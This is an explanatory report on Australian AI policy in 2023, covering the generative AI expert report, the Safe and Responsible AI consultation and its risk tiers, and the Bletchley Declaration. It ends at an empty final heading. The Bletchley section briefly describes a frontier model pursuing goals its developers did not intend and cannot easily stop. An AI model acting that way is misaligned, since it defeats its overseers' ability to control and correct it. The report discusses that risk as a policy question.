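# Australian AI policy in 2023: the generative AI report, the Safe and Responsible AI consultation, the schools framework and the Bletchley Declaration

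## What ministers were told about generative AI in March 2023

Australian AI policy in 2023 consisted mainly of four documents: an expert report on generative AI in March, a discussion paper on regulation in June, a national framework for schools later in the year, and the Bletchley Declaration, an international statement on AI safety that Australia signed in November. None created a binding AI law. All four followed the release of ChatGPT, a chatbot from the American company OpenAI, on 30 November 2022. ChatGPT had more than a million users after five days.

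ChatGPT is an example of generative AI, software that produces new text, images, sound or code in response to a prompt. It runs on a large language model (LLM). Developers build an LLM by training a program on a very large amount of text to predict which fragment of a word comes next. Each prediction leads to a small correction of the model's parameters, the adjustable numbers that store what it has learnt. To answer a question, the finished model predicts one fragment, adds it to the text and repeats the process. OpenAI also trained its model on sample answers and human ratings, so that it would respond helpfully instead of merely continuing the text. An LLM of this size is also a foundation model, a general-purpose model on which people can build many applications. A foundation model is "multimodal" if it handles images or sound as well as text.

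### Australia's laws before June 2023

Australia had no statute written for AI when ChatGPT appeared, but it had technology-neutral laws, which apply whatever tool a person uses. The Privacy Act limits what government agencies and larger companies may do with personal information, though it exempts most businesses with a turnover of $3 million or less. The Australian Consumer Law prohibits misleading conduct, and the courts had already applied it to an algorithm. In 2022 the Federal Court fined the hotel-comparison site Trivago $44.7 million for promising to help people find the cheapest rates when its ranking system favoured booking sites that paid it more. Copyright law covers the copying of books and pictures, and its closed list of exceptions includes none written for AI training. Under discrimination law, an employer is liable for rejecting an applicant on grounds of race, sex, age or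 disability, whether a manager or a program sorted the applications.

There was no general duty to assess the risks of an AI system before using it. People harmed by a system could complain afterwards, but only if they found out that software had been involved.

To guide conduct beforehand, the government relied on soft law, meaning principles, codes and standards without legal force. The main example was the AI Ethics Principles of 2019, eight voluntary principles that include fairness, transparency and contestability (the ability to challenge a decision). Both sides of politics could claim some credit for them. In his June 2023 statement *Safe and responsible AI*, the Labor industry minister, Ed Husic, credited his party's advocacy for making Australia one of the first countries to adopt such principles. The Department of the Prime Minister and Cabinet's 2023 briefing notes, *Artificial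 Intelligence (AI) and ChatGPT*, record that the work was done "under the previous government". They also list some smaller instruments: voluntary supply-chain principles from the Department of Home Affairs, an ethics framework that the Australian Signals Directorate applies to its own systems, and guidance on AI for public servants.

The Department of the Prime Minister and Cabinet prepared a brief for the Budget Estimates hearings of May 2023, where senators question public servants. Its prepared answer was that "No single agency leads AI policy issues", followed by the names of six that shared them. The industry department led only on AI as a "critical technology". Officials also drafted a reply in case a senator asked why the government was not doing more, which was essentially that it needed a considered approach. The Prime Minister's department had no use for ChatGPT in February and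 had not reviewed its security. By the time of the Estimates brief, it had blocked the chatbot on its network.

### Who asked for the report and who wrote it

In February 2023, Husic asked for expert advice from the National Science and Technology Council, which advises ministers on science and is chaired by the Prime Minister. The Council commissioned a report. The Australian Council of Learned Academies, an umbrella body for the country's scholarly academies, convened it with the academies of the humanities, of science, and of technological sciences and engineering. Australia's Chief Scientist names four lead authors: Genevieve Bell, an anthropologist; Jean Burgess and Julian Thomas, who study digital media; and Shazia Sadiq, a computer scientist.

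Twenty-four expert contributors and seven peer reviewers helped with the report, according to Dela Cruz (2023), in *Generative AI*, an announcement by the Centre of Excellence for Automated Decision-Making and Society. At least nine of the 31 belonged to that centre, which Thomas and Burgess ran. The centre studies what happens when courts, welfare offices and media platforms use automated systems, which may partly explain why the report is stronger on the technology's social setting than on its technical side.

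The report is dated 24 March 2023, ten days after OpenAI released GPT-4, the successor to ChatGPT's original model. The office of the Chief Scientist, Cathy Foley, published it on 1 June, the same day as the government's discussion paper on AI regulation. Foley was then also the Council's executive officer, but the report carries a disclaimer that it represents neither her view nor the government's. The Australian Council of Learned Academies likewise called it independent. Husic described it more loosely, as the Council's own paper and as "a scientific basis for discussions about the way forward". It is safer to read it as a summary of the evidence that four academics wrote in about a month.

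The report ministers received in March was not published until June, ten weeks later, so it could not cover developments in between. On 31 March the Italian privacy regulator ordered a ban on ChatGPT, and on 12 April it gave OpenAI until the end of the month to meet conditions such as checking users' ages.

### What Bell and her co-authors found

The Council had asked about the opportunities and risks of large language models and multimodal foundation models over the next two, five and ten years. It had also asked for examples of strategies that other advanced economies had adopted since the launch of models like ChatGPT.

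The Australian Council of Learned Academies' *Rapid Response Information Report* mostly left the long-range part of the first question unanswered. Its summary called it "almost impossible to accurately forecast opportunities over the next decade" because of the speed of innovation, the scale of investment and the lack of technical information. The lack of information had become acute that month, because OpenAI's technical report on GPT-4 withheld even the size of the model. The report considered known risks clearer, but expected new categories of risk to be hard to foresee. In the shorter term, it expected effects on banking and finance, public services, education and the creative industries, and it pointed to early uses in hospitals (reading medical images, pulling together patient records) and in engineering design.

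The report declined to forecast two or five years ahead, so it made no prediction that could prove wrong. The two-year period ended in March 2025, and the five-year period ends in March 2028. By late 2026 the best models work as agents, often finish software tasks that would take a skilled person a day or more, and have proved some famous open conjectures in mathematics. The summary's list of fields includes neither software nor mathematics. It fairly described the ChatGPT of early 2023 as a language model with a good deal of data processing before and after to make it pleasant to use, but that description gave a minister little reason to expect these advances. A few scenarios, or a list of signs to watch for, would have been more useful to someone who had to plan under the uncertainty it described.

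The generative AI report's firmest finding was that a few companies, mostly in the United States and China, did most of the work of building the models and disclosed little about it. OpenAI alone had received US$10 billion from Microsoft in 2023. The report described Australia's core capacity in language models as relatively weak. It raised the question of whether the country had enough computing power, skilled practitioners and scientific expertise, and whether its policies on education and critical technologies were adequate. This assessment still holds in late 2026, although Chinese developers now offer downloadable models that trail the best closed ones by some months. An Australian company can therefore run a strong model on its own machines, but it still depends on someone abroad to train it.

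On risk, Bell and her co-authors used three classes. Technical risks arise from the system itself. Contextual and social risks arise from where and how people use it, so that the same model may be harmless in one office and dangerous in another. Systemic risks fall on whole institutions, markets or societies. The briefing notes from the Department of the Prime Minister and Cabinet contain a case that fits each class:

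- Technical: biased or badly written algorithms lead to faulty decisions.
- Contextual: a cloned voice gets past a voiceprint check. Voice cloning is a nuisance in many settings, but Services Australia (the welfare agency) and the Australian Taxation Office both used voiceprints to identify callers.
- Systemic: deepfakes and false information, in quantities nobody had seen before, wear down trust in democracy.

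Each class calls for a different remedy. A developer in California can test for bias before release, but could not learn from testing that an Australian agency uses voiceprints, which only the agency could know. Neither the developer nor the agency, acting alone, can do much about the third class.

The generative AI report also divided the life of a model into six stages and paired each stage with a safeguard. Given the report's finding about concentration, the early safeguards are hard for Australia to apply. Data gathering and training happen overseas, inside companies that publish little, so a safeguard on training data may be the right one and still be beyond an Australian regulator's reach. Australian rules work best later, when a local bank or hospital puts the finished model to use, but by then many of the choices that shape its behaviour have already been made.

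For the second question they compared the European Union, Canada, the United States and China. The officials' briefing notes cover much of the same ground and show how far apart the four stood:

| Jurisdiction | Approach in early 2023 |
| --- | --- |
| European Union | A proposed AI Act whose duties grow with the risk of the use, and new liability rules to help people whom AI products harm |
| Canada | A proposed Artificial Intelligence and Data Act, with national requirements for design and use and prohibitions on some seriously harmful conduct |
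| United States | A voluntary risk management framework (January 2023), a non-binding Blueprint for an AI Bill of Rights, and an executive order on federal agencies' own use of AI |
| China | Binding rules on synthetic media from January 2023, and a block on ChatGPT |

Hardly anything in this table is a response to ChatGPT. The European Commission proposed its Act in April 2021 and the Canadian government its bill in June 2022, both with earlier kinds of AI in mind, such as programs that score loan applicants. The Council had asked about strategies "since the launch of models like ChatGPT", but very few existed four months after that launch. Britain published its white paper on AI regulation on 29 March, five days too late to be included. The table therefore showed ministers how other governments had planned to regulate AI before generative models became the main concern. This was still useful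 because Australia would have to fit in with those plans.

### Weak points

The report makes no recommendations because neither of the Council's questions asked what Australia should do. This can be defended, since academics can agree on a description of the evidence in a month much more easily than on a bill, and ministers keep the choice of policy for themselves. The drawback is that the report neither ranks the risks nor indicates which of them existing law already handles. Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer (2023), a law firm, described the June discussion paper as informed by the report, and Burgess told Dela Cruz it was "incredibly gratifying" to have helped inform the government's approach. But the report gave officials only a vocabulary and a set of foreign examples, and they had to start from scratch on whether to make new law or rely on existing law.

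The generative AI report mentions existential risk, the idea that advanced AI could cause human extinction or a comparable disaster, mainly as a public worry that could polarise debate. It does not examine the arguments for or against the idea, so readers cannot tell from it whether the worry is reasonable. Leaving out those arguments was ordinary for social scientists and many computer scientists in March 2023, but it looked harder to justify by November, when Australia signed the Bletchley Declaration, which referred to catastrophic harm.

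The report also wrongly gives GPT-4 100 trillion parameters, while one of its own footnotes correctly states that the model's size is unknown, because OpenAI had not disclosed it. The figure had circulated online as a rumour for months, and its size makes it doubtful. GPT-3, OpenAI's 2020 model, had 175 billion parameters, so GPT-4 would have to be about 570 times larger. At the usual two bytes per parameter, 100 trillion parameters fill 200 terabytes. The better data-centre chips of the time held 80 gigabytes each, so OpenAI would have needed about 2,500 of them to hold one copy of the model, which it offered through a US$20-a-month subscription.

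No finding depends on the number, but a minister might well have repeated it. Four lead authors and seven reviewers did not catch it, even though missing technical information is one of the document's own complaints.

### How much money the 2023–24 budget gave to AI

The government brought down its budget on 9 May, between the writing of the report and its release. Three figures for AI funding circulated. Husic cited $41 million (all figures are in Australian dollars). *Federal Budget measures for business*, by the employers' association Ai Group, put it at $75.7 million. *Gov starts to consider Australian AI regulation*, an article on the technology news site iTnews, reported a "$101.2 million investment in responsible AI". Each figure is real, but they count different things. Officials used a fourth, $86.5 million, in their briefing notes.

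| Amount | Period | What it covers |
| --- | --- | --- |
| $41.2 million | Five years from 2022–23 | The responsible AI part of the new package: the National AI Centre, its Responsible AI Network and the Responsible AI Adopt program |
| $75.7 million | Four years from 2023–24 | The industry department's budget line for "Artificial Intelligence Initiatives" |
| $86.5 million | Five years from 2022–23 | The same line with 2022–23 included |
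| $101.2 million | Five years from 2022–23 | The new package for AI and quantum technology together |

The budget measure *Growing Australia's Critical Technologies Industries* provided $101.2 million for quantum technology and AI. The Department of Industry, Science and Resources split this into $41.2 million for responsible AI, $40.2 million for a challenge program that would start with quantum projects, and $19.8 million for a quantum research and development centre. Nearly 60 per cent of the money therefore went to quantum, and iTnews was wrong to describe the whole sum as AI funding.

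The $75.7 million is the sum of $20.5 million, $23.3 million, $19.5 million and $12.4 million over four years in the Department of Industry, Science and Resources' *Portfolio Budget Statements* (2023). Adding the $10.8 million for 2022–23 gives the officials' $86.5 million. This line is much larger than the $41.2 million, but the reason is less certain because the table does not break the line down. It probably includes commitments from earlier budgets, because it had money for 2022–23, before the new programs began, and the officials said its purpose included "training the workforce of tomorrow", which is not among the new measures.

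Most of the new AI money was for getting businesses to use AI well. Of the $41.2 million, $17 million was for the Adopt program, which offered grants of $3 million to $5 million to centres that would help small and medium-sized firms without AI expertise. Grant holders had to match the funding. None of the announced items was for computing power or for training an Australian language model, although Bell and her co-authors had asked about both capacities six weeks earlier. A sum of this size probably could not have done much there anyway, since it was less than a third of one per cent of what Microsoft had put into OpenAI.

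The government funded the whole package by redirecting money within the industry portfolio, including $124.2 million that the previous Coalition government had set aside for AI. In the InnovationAus article *Govt backs quantum and AI industries with $101m*, Brookes calculated that this effectively cut about $30 million from earlier AI allocations. The Coalition had struggled to spend the funds in its 2021 AI Action Plan, and Labor had then left the plan's future undecided for a year. The new budget scrapped the plan's digital centres, AI challenge program and regional grants, and the savings helped to pay for the quantum centre.

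## Existing law or new law: the Safe and Responsible AI consultation

Three weeks after the budget, on 1 June 2023, the Department of Industry, Science and Resources published its discussion paper, *Safe and Responsible AI in Australia*, with 20 questions for the public. The paper listed possible measures, some voluntary and some binding, from public education and technical standards to bans, but did not commit the government to any of them. Mellis and Thomas (2023), in *An AI balancing act*, a guide from the law firm MinterEllison, expected ministers to choose a mixture. Many of the questions concerned one of the measures, a draft scheme for regulating AI according to risk.

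### The draft scheme

Under a risk-based approach, the duties on whoever builds or uses an AI system increase with the harm the use could cause. The department's draft had three tiers, based on how severe the effects would be, how long they would last and whether they could be reversed.

| Tier | Effects | The department's examples |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Low | Minor, and limited, reversible or brief | Spam filters, general chatbots, AI in business processes |
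| Medium | High, ongoing and difficult to reverse | Judging loan applications, hiring and evaluating staff, chatbots for emergency services |
| High | Very high, and systemic, irreversible or perpetual | Robots for medical procedures, safety-related car parts, real-time decisions in self-driving cars |

The consultation paper put general chatbots in the low-risk tier with spam filters, even though ChatGPT had prompted the consultation. This is apparently because the tiers are based on how a system is used. A chatbot that helps someone write a wedding speech can do little damage, while one that answers calls to an ambulance service is one tier higher. But a general chatbot has no fixed use, and the person writing the speech may ask it about chest pain an hour later. The department seems to have noticed this problem, since it asked separately how the scheme should treat foundation models.

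The duties were much the same in every tier, but their strictness varied. Corrs Chambers Westgarth's *Calculated risk* (2023), another law firm's guide, lists them. For example, an employer might buy a program that ranks job applicants, which the department's examples put in the medium tier. The employer would assess the program's likely effects before using it. The safest systems would need only a basic self-assessment and the riskiest would need assessment by independent experts, so a hiring tool would presumably fall somewhere between. The employer would tell applicants that software was helping to judge them. Depending on how complex and risky the decision was, a person might have to approve the result (the "human in the loop"), and applicants could get an explanation of it. The employer would also train the staff who ran the program, and monitor and document its performance through internal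 checks or, where the duties were strictest, external audits.

Discrimination law in 2023 required none of these steps.

The Department of Industry, Science and Resources first set a deadline of 26 July for submissions, then extended it to 4 August. It received over 500, about a fifth of them from individuals, according to its paper *Australian Government's interim response to safe and responsible AI consultation*. Another 345 people attended virtual town halls, and over 200 attended roundtables. The department published 448 of the submissions, and Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer found that respondents disagreed even on how to define AI.

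### What the submissions asked for

According to the Australian Government's *Safe and Responsible AI in Australia Consultation, Interim Response* (2024), almost all respondents to the consultation wanted the government to act on the harms of AI, and they broadly agreed that voluntary commitments from companies were not enough. Industry groups preferred to strengthen existing laws through amendments or guidance, while consumer and academic groups were more likely to want new laws, or an AI Act like the one the European Union was then negotiating.

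Banking illustrates the industry case. A bank that uses a program to assess loans already answers to privacy and financial regulators for the result. Under a separate AI law, it would have to satisfy two sets of rules, possibly conflicting, for the same loan. National Australia Bank therefore wanted the government to raise awareness of how current law applies to AI, and to legislate specifically only where a material risk fell outside it, according to the law firm Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer. Atlassian, an Australian software company, thought a mix of binding and soft law would probably work best at that early stage. The Australian Chamber of Commerce and Industry's *Response to the ‘Safe and Responsible Artificial Intelligence (AI) in Australia’* stressed harmony with international frameworks, so that local businesses could keep growing. These submissions sought less duplication, not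 an absence of regulation. However, the law firm reviewed only a sample, so its account may omit businesses that were more opposed to regulation.

Consumer advocates also wanted to begin with general law, but they thought it much weaker than the bank did. In its submission, *Safe and responsible AI in Australia* (2023), the Consumer Policy Research Centre, a think tank funded by the Victorian government, gave the example of a supermarket that buys data about its customers' online behaviour and uses AI to offer them different prices. In the example, people on very low incomes who do not shop online elsewhere end up paying more for essentials. Australian law did not forbid this, because it had no general ban on treating customers unfairly. The United States has had one since the 1930s, and in July 2023 the Federal Trade Commission was using it to investigate OpenAI.

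The Centre wanted a similar ban, a stronger Privacy Act, a general duty to supply safe products and more money for regulators. It also wanted a few AI-specific rules, at minimum a requirement that businesses label their use of AI. It feared that an AI law without the broader measures would leave gaps for rogue businesses. Its example was the Consumer Data Right, a scheme for sharing customers' data between companies. The scheme's own privacy rules stop applying once the data leave it.

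Davis, Farthing and Santow (2023) made the fullest argument for an AI Act in *Safe and responsible AI in Australia*, written for the Human Technology Institute at the University of Technology Sydney. They thought that government and industry had relied too long on ethics principles, which had done little to change behaviour. They argued that Australians should have protections equal to those of Europeans, and that Australian firms selling AI products in Europe would have to meet some European rules anyway. But they advised against copying the European text. Most obligations would stay technology-neutral, with special rules only where neutral ones failed, as they believed had happened with facial recognition. The Act would be a framework to support an AI commissioner, a search for gaps in the law and an assurance scheme for private companies.

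The Gradient Institute, a nonprofit that researches and audits AI systems, criticised the tiers themselves. In *Safe and Responsible AI in Australia*, McCalman, Caetano and colleagues (2023) pointed out that risk has more than one dimension. A system may be very likely to discriminate but very unlikely to spread misinformation, and a single rating does not show which risk needs attention. Each precaution also addresses only particular risks. Telling job applicants that software will rank them, for example, does not correct biased training data. A fixed list of duties for each tier would therefore require companies to take precautions that do not help and leave some real dangers unaddressed.

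They also foresaw that, because experts disagree about what counts as AI, a developer could evade the law by modifying a product until it fell outside the legal definition. Robodebt, Australia's worst experience with automation, supports their concern. The government used the scheme to send unlawful debt notices to hundreds of thousands of welfare recipients. It relied on averaging people's annual income, which few definitions of AI would cover.

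McCalman and his co-authors wanted the government to enforce, clarify and update the laws of each sector, along with general laws on privacy, discrimination and consumer protection. They also wanted it to set up an expert body to help the regulators. They made an exception for the most capable models, whose dangers they thought came from their development rather than their use. The UNSW Allens Hub (2023), a group of academics at the University of New South Wales, likewise preferred the Swiss approach, which mainly changes existing laws, to the European one.

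Industry and everyone else were less clearly divided than officials suggested. Kimberlee Weatherall, a law professor at the University of Sydney, contributed to the Gradient submission and led the one from the Centre of Excellence for Automated Decision-Making and Society, which gave the risk-based approach "qualified support".

### Whether existing law prevents harm

The case for relying on existing law depends on deterrence. An employer that could lose a discrimination claim has good reason to check its hiring tool before using it. In some sectors, such as medical devices and motor vehicles, the law also requires safety checks before sale. The draft tiers were odd in this respect, because they would have placed the heaviest duties on surgical robots and cars, which already had safety regulators, and lighter duties on hiring, where no regulator checked the software in advance.

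The threat of enforcement doesn't deter harm that nobody notices. The Consumer Policy Research Centre argued that enforcement usually begins after people have lost money or worse, and that someone whom a program has treated badly may never suspect that incomplete data or a false assumption was the cause. Even a known breach may cost a company little. Consumer guarantees, the legal promises about the quality of goods and services, carried no civil penalties in 2023. A regulator could sue a company for breaching them, but the court could only order the remedy the customer was already owed.

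Weatherall, Bednarz and colleagues (2023), in *ADM+S submission to the Safe and responsible AI in Australia discussion paper*, added that people with a discrimination or privacy complaint had to go to a regulator first, and the regulators could not investigate everything. Evidence was also hard to get. In New South Wales, an applicant who had been denied a social housing benefit by an algorithm requested information about the algorithm under freedom of information law, but the request failed, largely because of trade secrets.

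All this favours ex-ante regulation, meaning rules that companies must meet before harm occurs. But Weatherall and colleagues saw a weakness in it. If a law tells companies to find and reduce risks, they wrote, there must be an "or what?" A company that assesses its hiring tool badly has little to fear unless the resulting discrimination is itself illegal and someone can enforce the law against it. Europe was adding its AI Act to a large body of such law, whereas Australia had no federal human rights act and no legal remedy for some harms from AI. On this view, Australia should repair its existing law first, whether or not an AI Act follows. Nothing in the industry case seems to answer this, because a bank's objection to a second set of rules, though reasonable, assumes that the existing rules work.

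### Who chooses the tier

The draft seemed to let each organisation rate the risk of its own system. The organisation knows the system best, but a lower rating saves it money. European legislators had avoided this conflict of interest by listing high-risk uses in the Act. But a category as broad as education can include software that merely helps to process exam results as well as software that decides the grades.

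Weatherall and colleagues proposed a compromise in which regulations would presume that certain uses are high-risk, but an organisation could claim a lower rating if it kept a written assessment to justify it. A regulator could audit the assessment later, and a named person in the organisation might also have to endorse the rating. This would create a record and identify someone to question about it, though it would not guarantee honest ratings. Davis and colleagues wanted to tie risk to people's legal rights and to weigh likelihood as well as severity, which would leave organisations less room to interpret risk in their own favour.

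Even better assessors would have had to use definitions that gave strange results. The draft counted brief or reversible effects as low-risk. An agency can reverse a computer's mistake by restoring a welfare payment, but by then the recipient may have missed the rent and become homeless. If one employer uses the hiring tool and wrongly rejects an applicant, the damage is limited. If most employers in an industry use the same tool, it can shut that applicant out of the industry, and the harm begins to look systemic. The right tier would then depend on how many employers had bought the tool, which the employer filling in the assessment may not know.

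### Human oversight and bans

Google supported keeping a human in the loop for high-risk uses. A person can notice an absurd result and take responsibility for the decision, but the department conceded that human review might be too burdensome where AI works at scale. If a recruiter spent five minutes checking the program's assessment of each of 1,000 applicants, it would take 83 hours, or about two working weeks, which would remove much of the reason for buying the program.

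Weatherall and colleagues had a more serious doubt, that human oversight can increase or obscure a system's problems. A recruiter who approves whatever the program recommends adds very little judgement to the decision. They also cited research in which explanations of an AI system's results made people overconfident in it, so two of the draft's safeguards could fail together. A reviewer with enough time, information and authority to overrule the program may still catch many problems, but a rule that merely requires a human somewhere in the process does not provide those things.

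Unlike the European proposal, the draft had no tier for unacceptable uses, and the department asked whether Australia should ban any uses of AI. Submissions suggested banning behavioural manipulation, social scoring (rating citizens on their conduct) and large-scale real-time facial recognition. An advantage of a ban is that it doesn't rely on a company's risk assessment.

The usual reply is that the same technology can be harmful in one setting and valuable in another. Davis and colleagues gave the example of facial analysis, which an employer might use to watch workers and a blind person might use to read the emotions of people nearby. Their institute's model law for facial recognition prohibits high-risk uses by default, but a regulator can permit a use that human rights law would justify. There are further exceptions for research, policing and national security. This answers the objection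 fairly well, although much depends on the regulator and on how wide the police exception becomes. Weatherall's group thought a consultation like this one, dominated by specialists, was the wrong place to settle such limits, and asked for a public debate that included the people affected.

### The guardrails

In January 2024 the Australian Government provisionally sided with those who wanted prevention, accepting that existing laws "likely do not adequately prevent AI-facilitated harms before they occur". It promised to consult on mandatory guardrails (duties of testing, transparency and accountability) for organisations that develop or deploy AI in high-risk settings. It left open whether these would go into existing acts or a new one. It proposed no bans and wanted low-risk uses to continue largely unimpeded.

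Some work began at once. The National AI Centre would write a voluntary safety standard with industry, the department would look into voluntary labels and watermarks for AI-generated material, and a temporary expert group would advise on the guardrails. Submitters had asked for a permanent body, which the government said it might consider later. The interim response also itemised the $75.7 million in the 2023–24 budget. The largest item, $34.5 million, continued existing graduate training programs.

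The interim response did not firmly promise legislation, though many readers took it that way. The government's immediate focus is "what" mandatory safeguards would be appropriate in one passage, but "whether" they are appropriate at all in another.

The next document, the Department of Industry, Science and Resources' *Safe and responsible AI in Australia* (2024), was firmer. This proposals paper, which Husic released in September 2024, described the regulatory system as "not fit for purpose" for the distinct risks of AI and set out ten guardrails. *Australia Proposes Mandatory Guardrails for AI* (Abbott, 2024) highlighted three of them: testing of models, human oversight, and a right for people to challenge automated decisions. The right to challenge decisions would have gone further than the 2023 draft, which offered a rejected job applicant an explanation but no stated way to contest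 the result.

The paper also proposed a definition of high-risk AI and gave three options for the form of the law, according to ADM+S's *Australian Government proposes ‘Mandatory Guardrails’ for High-Risk AI*. The government could adapt existing laws field by field, pass framework legislation to change them together, or enact a single AI Act for the whole economy. The choice between existing and new law, raised in June 2023, was still open after 15 months of consultation and analysis. The new consultation ran from 5 September to 4 October, and the department had published 275 submissions by mid-October, according to *Taking responsibility* (Ornelas, Gordon and Mellis, 2024).

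No bill followed. Husic left the portfolio in May 2025. Later that year the Productivity Commission, the government's economic advisory body, recommended pausing mandatory guardrails while officials looked for gaps in existing law. The Gradient Institute (2025) objected that this assumed both that AI would change slowly enough for the search to keep up and that regulators and courts had the technical skill to carry it out. It also disputed that a use-by-use approach could handle every form of AI, consistent with the exception it had made in 2023 for the most capable models.

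The government announced its National AI Plan on 2 December 2025 and dropped the guardrails. MinterEllison's *Australia introduces a national AI plan* explains that there would be no standalone AI Act either. Under the Plan, established laws would "remain the foundation" for dealing with AI risks (quoted in IAPP's *Australia unveils AI policy roadmap*). Goldenfein, Parker and Weatherall (2025) called this a "major reversal" in *Australia’s national AI plan has just been released. Who exactly will benefit?* All three had worked on the 2023 submission that asked for ex-ante rules.

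According to the law firm Maddocks, the Plan's reasoning is that Australian law is largely technology-neutral and therefore fit for purpose. That cannot be the whole explanation, because the law was just as neutral in January 2024, when the same government found it insufficient. The Plan does allow for targeted reforms or new laws as risks emerge, which is close to what National Australia Bank asked for in 2023. For an employer using a hiring tool, the Plan made none of the precautions in the original draft compulsory.

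## Catastrophic risk and the Bletchley Declaration

Most of the consultation was about AI that companies already used, such as programs that rank job applicants. But some respondents wanted ministers to plan for a future system that kills very large numbers of people, either because somebody misuses it or because its developers lose control of it. The extreme case is existential risk, which Bell and her co-authors had treated mainly as a public worry.

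Days before the discussion paper came out, a group of AI scientists and company leaders declared that "mitigating the risk of extinction from AI" should be a global priority, like preventing pandemics and nuclear war. On 1 June the television presenter David Koch read this out to Husic and asked what AI could do. According to the Australian Government's transcript, *Interview with David Koch, Sunrise, Seven Network*, Husic cited Robodebt and did not discuss extinction. He said automated decisions had already hurt people and the government did not want a repeat.

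### Calls to plan for catastrophe

In July 2023 a campaign called Australians for AI Safety published an open letter asking Husic to recognise that AI could cause catastrophic or existential harm, deal with such uncertain risks alongside the known ones, work with other countries on governance, and support research into AI safety. The signatories included Richard Dazeley, a professor of AI at Deakin University. In the campaign's press release *Australian AI leaders join global call for safe AI*, Dazeley argued that it was unsafe and unethical to release ever more advanced models before anyone had the tools to analyse and monitor them. He wanted regulation to require transparency from AI labs.

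The press release relied heavily on authority, quoting UN Secretary-General António Guterres's call to take scientists' warnings seriously. Jenna Ong, a community organiser in Canberra, came closest to an argument when she said she did not know whether AI was an existential risk but thought common-sense precautions were worth taking "just in case". This is a good argument for cheap measures, such as a government laboratory to test models. It is weaker for expensive ones, because the same reasoning would justify some precaution against almost any imaginable disaster. To justify expensive measures, ministers would have needed to know roughly how likely the disaster was, and nobody could give them a reliable figure.

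Good Ancestors Policy, a charity whose chief executive, Greg Sadler, was also the campaign's spokesperson, made more detailed requests in its own submission. It wanted public funding for safety research, an Australian laboratory to assess models and build safe ones, more AI expertise in government, and a legal system that held people accountable for harm caused by their AI. It also asked for action on present harms, including misinformation and biased algorithms.

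The Gradient Institute complained that the department had neither acknowledged nor addressed the dangers of frontier AI, the most capable general-purpose models of the day. Tiers based on use could not easily have addressed them, since a model that can help somebody write malicious software can do so whether the developer sells it for customer service or for homework. The institute wanted Australia to invest in safety standards for these models and in ways of checking compliance, promote international agreements on them, and then apply them at home.

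According to the law firm HSF Kramer, OpenAI suggested registration and licensing requirements for future generations of foundation models, with voluntary commitments in the meantime. The phrase "future generations" suggests that ChatGPT would not have needed a licence. A large company can afford a licence more easily than a new competitor can, which is a reason to examine the proposal carefully but not to reject it. Because companies trained these models overseas, a useful Australian licence would have had to cover offering models to Australians as well as training them.

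### The case for present harms

Sadler accused Husic of dismissing catastrophic harm as "darkly negative". The campaign's press release quotes only those two words and gives no date or setting for them, so it is unclear whether he meant the warnings or the general mood of the debate. His longer statements are less dismissive. AAP's *Australia considers ban on high risk AI technology*, a news report on the June launch, reported that he was concerned with risks that "undermine confidence in decision-making and create misinformation". Five months later he told reporters in London that he was "not worried about robots taking over", though he was worried that AI-generated disinformation might.

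That line makes him sound more dismissive than he was. In the Australian Government's *Press conference, AI Safety Summit, London* (2023), he also recalled people in the consultation asking for a "circuit breaker" or a "handbrake" for technology that worked against their interests. He accepted that this discussion was necessary but did not want it to crowd out more immediate problems, such as biased data in health insurance decisions or AI's effect on jobs. Richard Marles, the Deputy Prime Minister, also thought it important to consider existential risk early, while short-term risks such as privacy breaches and more sophisticated phishing were getting people's attention. Both ministers were setting priorities, and neither argued that catastrophe was impossible.

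Some American researchers went further. In the Popular Science article *Big Tech's latest AI doomsday warning*, Dylan Baker, an engineer at the Distributed AI Research Institute, which promotes ethical AI development, called the extinction statement "self-serving hype disguised as raising the alarm". Baker thought it distracted the public and regulators from "the concrete harms of AI today", including algorithmic harm, exploited labour, stolen data and damage to the climate.

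The charge of self-interest fits OpenAI better than Dazeley, who had no model to sell. A company's motives also do not determine whether the risk is real. The point about distraction is more serious, because a small regulator that focuses on bioweapons has less time to oversee software used in hiring. In 2023, though, both sides wanted many of the same things, including testing before release, more openness from developers and better-equipped regulators.

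They differed most over evidence. Robodebt had happened and a royal commission was investigating it, but there was no example of an AI catastrophe. Giving priority to harms that have already happened is sensible when a government can correct its mistakes afterwards, but it is a poor rule for irreversible harms, which were the subject of the open letter.

### What Australia agreed to in November 2023

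The British government held the first AI Safety Summit at Bletchley Park on 1 and 2 November 2023. Marles and Husic attended for Australia.

Australia signed the resulting declaration on 1 November 2023, though sources differ on the date, partly because the declaration's title gives both days of the summit. The UK Government's *Countries agree to safe and responsible development of frontier AI* (2023) and *Chair's Summary of the AI Safety Summit 2023, Bletchley Park* (2023) both date the agreement to 1 November. Husic's announcement, the Australian Government's *Australia signs the Bletchley Declaration at AI Safety Summit*, says Australia signed "today", but it also describes a testing arrangement that governments made on 2 November, so he probably issued it after the event. "Signed" may be too formal a word, since the British documents say that countries "agreed" to the text.

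The countries were most concerned about cybersecurity and biotechnology. The UK Government's *The Bletchley Declaration by Countries Attending the AI Safety Summit* (2023) defines frontier AI as highly capable general-purpose models that match or exceed the most advanced ones of the day, along with some narrow systems that could cause similar harm. It names two sources of danger, deliberate misuse and "unintended issues of control relating to alignment with human intent", in which a model may pursue something its developers did not want and cannot easily stop. The passage campaigners had hoped for refers to "serious, even catastrophic, harm, either deliberate or unintentional", but the declaration does not use the words "extinction" or "existential". The countries also call bias, privacy and fairness critically important, so Husic could endorse the text without changing his priorities.

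The signatories resolved to build a shared scientific understanding of frontier risks, develop risk-based policies in their own countries, support a network of safety researchers and meet again in 2024. These commitments were not binding, and the text has no penalties, no body to check compliance and room for approaches that differ with "national circumstances". The signatories wrote that developers of unusually powerful models have a "particularly strong responsibility" for safety, but only encouraged them to be open about how they would meet it. Information Age, the magazine of the Australian Computer Society, compared the result to the broad statements that the Group of Seven had made a week earlier. The loose wording probably helped get both China and the United States to agree.

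Australia joined two other initiatives that week that are easily confused with the declaration. One was the testing arrangement of 2 November, which included ten countries, the European Union and ten companies, but not China. According to the UK Government's *Safety Testing* (2023), governments recognised that they had a growing role in seeing that outsiders evaluated the frontier models developed in their own countries. They planned to share results, when it was safe to do so, with the countries where companies would release those models. Australia developed no such models, so it was likely to receive other countries' findings more than contribute its own.

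The other was an American initiative, the Declaration on Responsible Military Use of Artificial Intelligence and Autonomy. According to the Australian Government's *Australia joins declaration on safe and responsible artificial intelligence in the military* (2023), it calls on states to keep military AI consistent with international law, train the people who use it and put safeguards in place. The Bletchley Declaration does not mention military AI.

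### Why the government's wording changed

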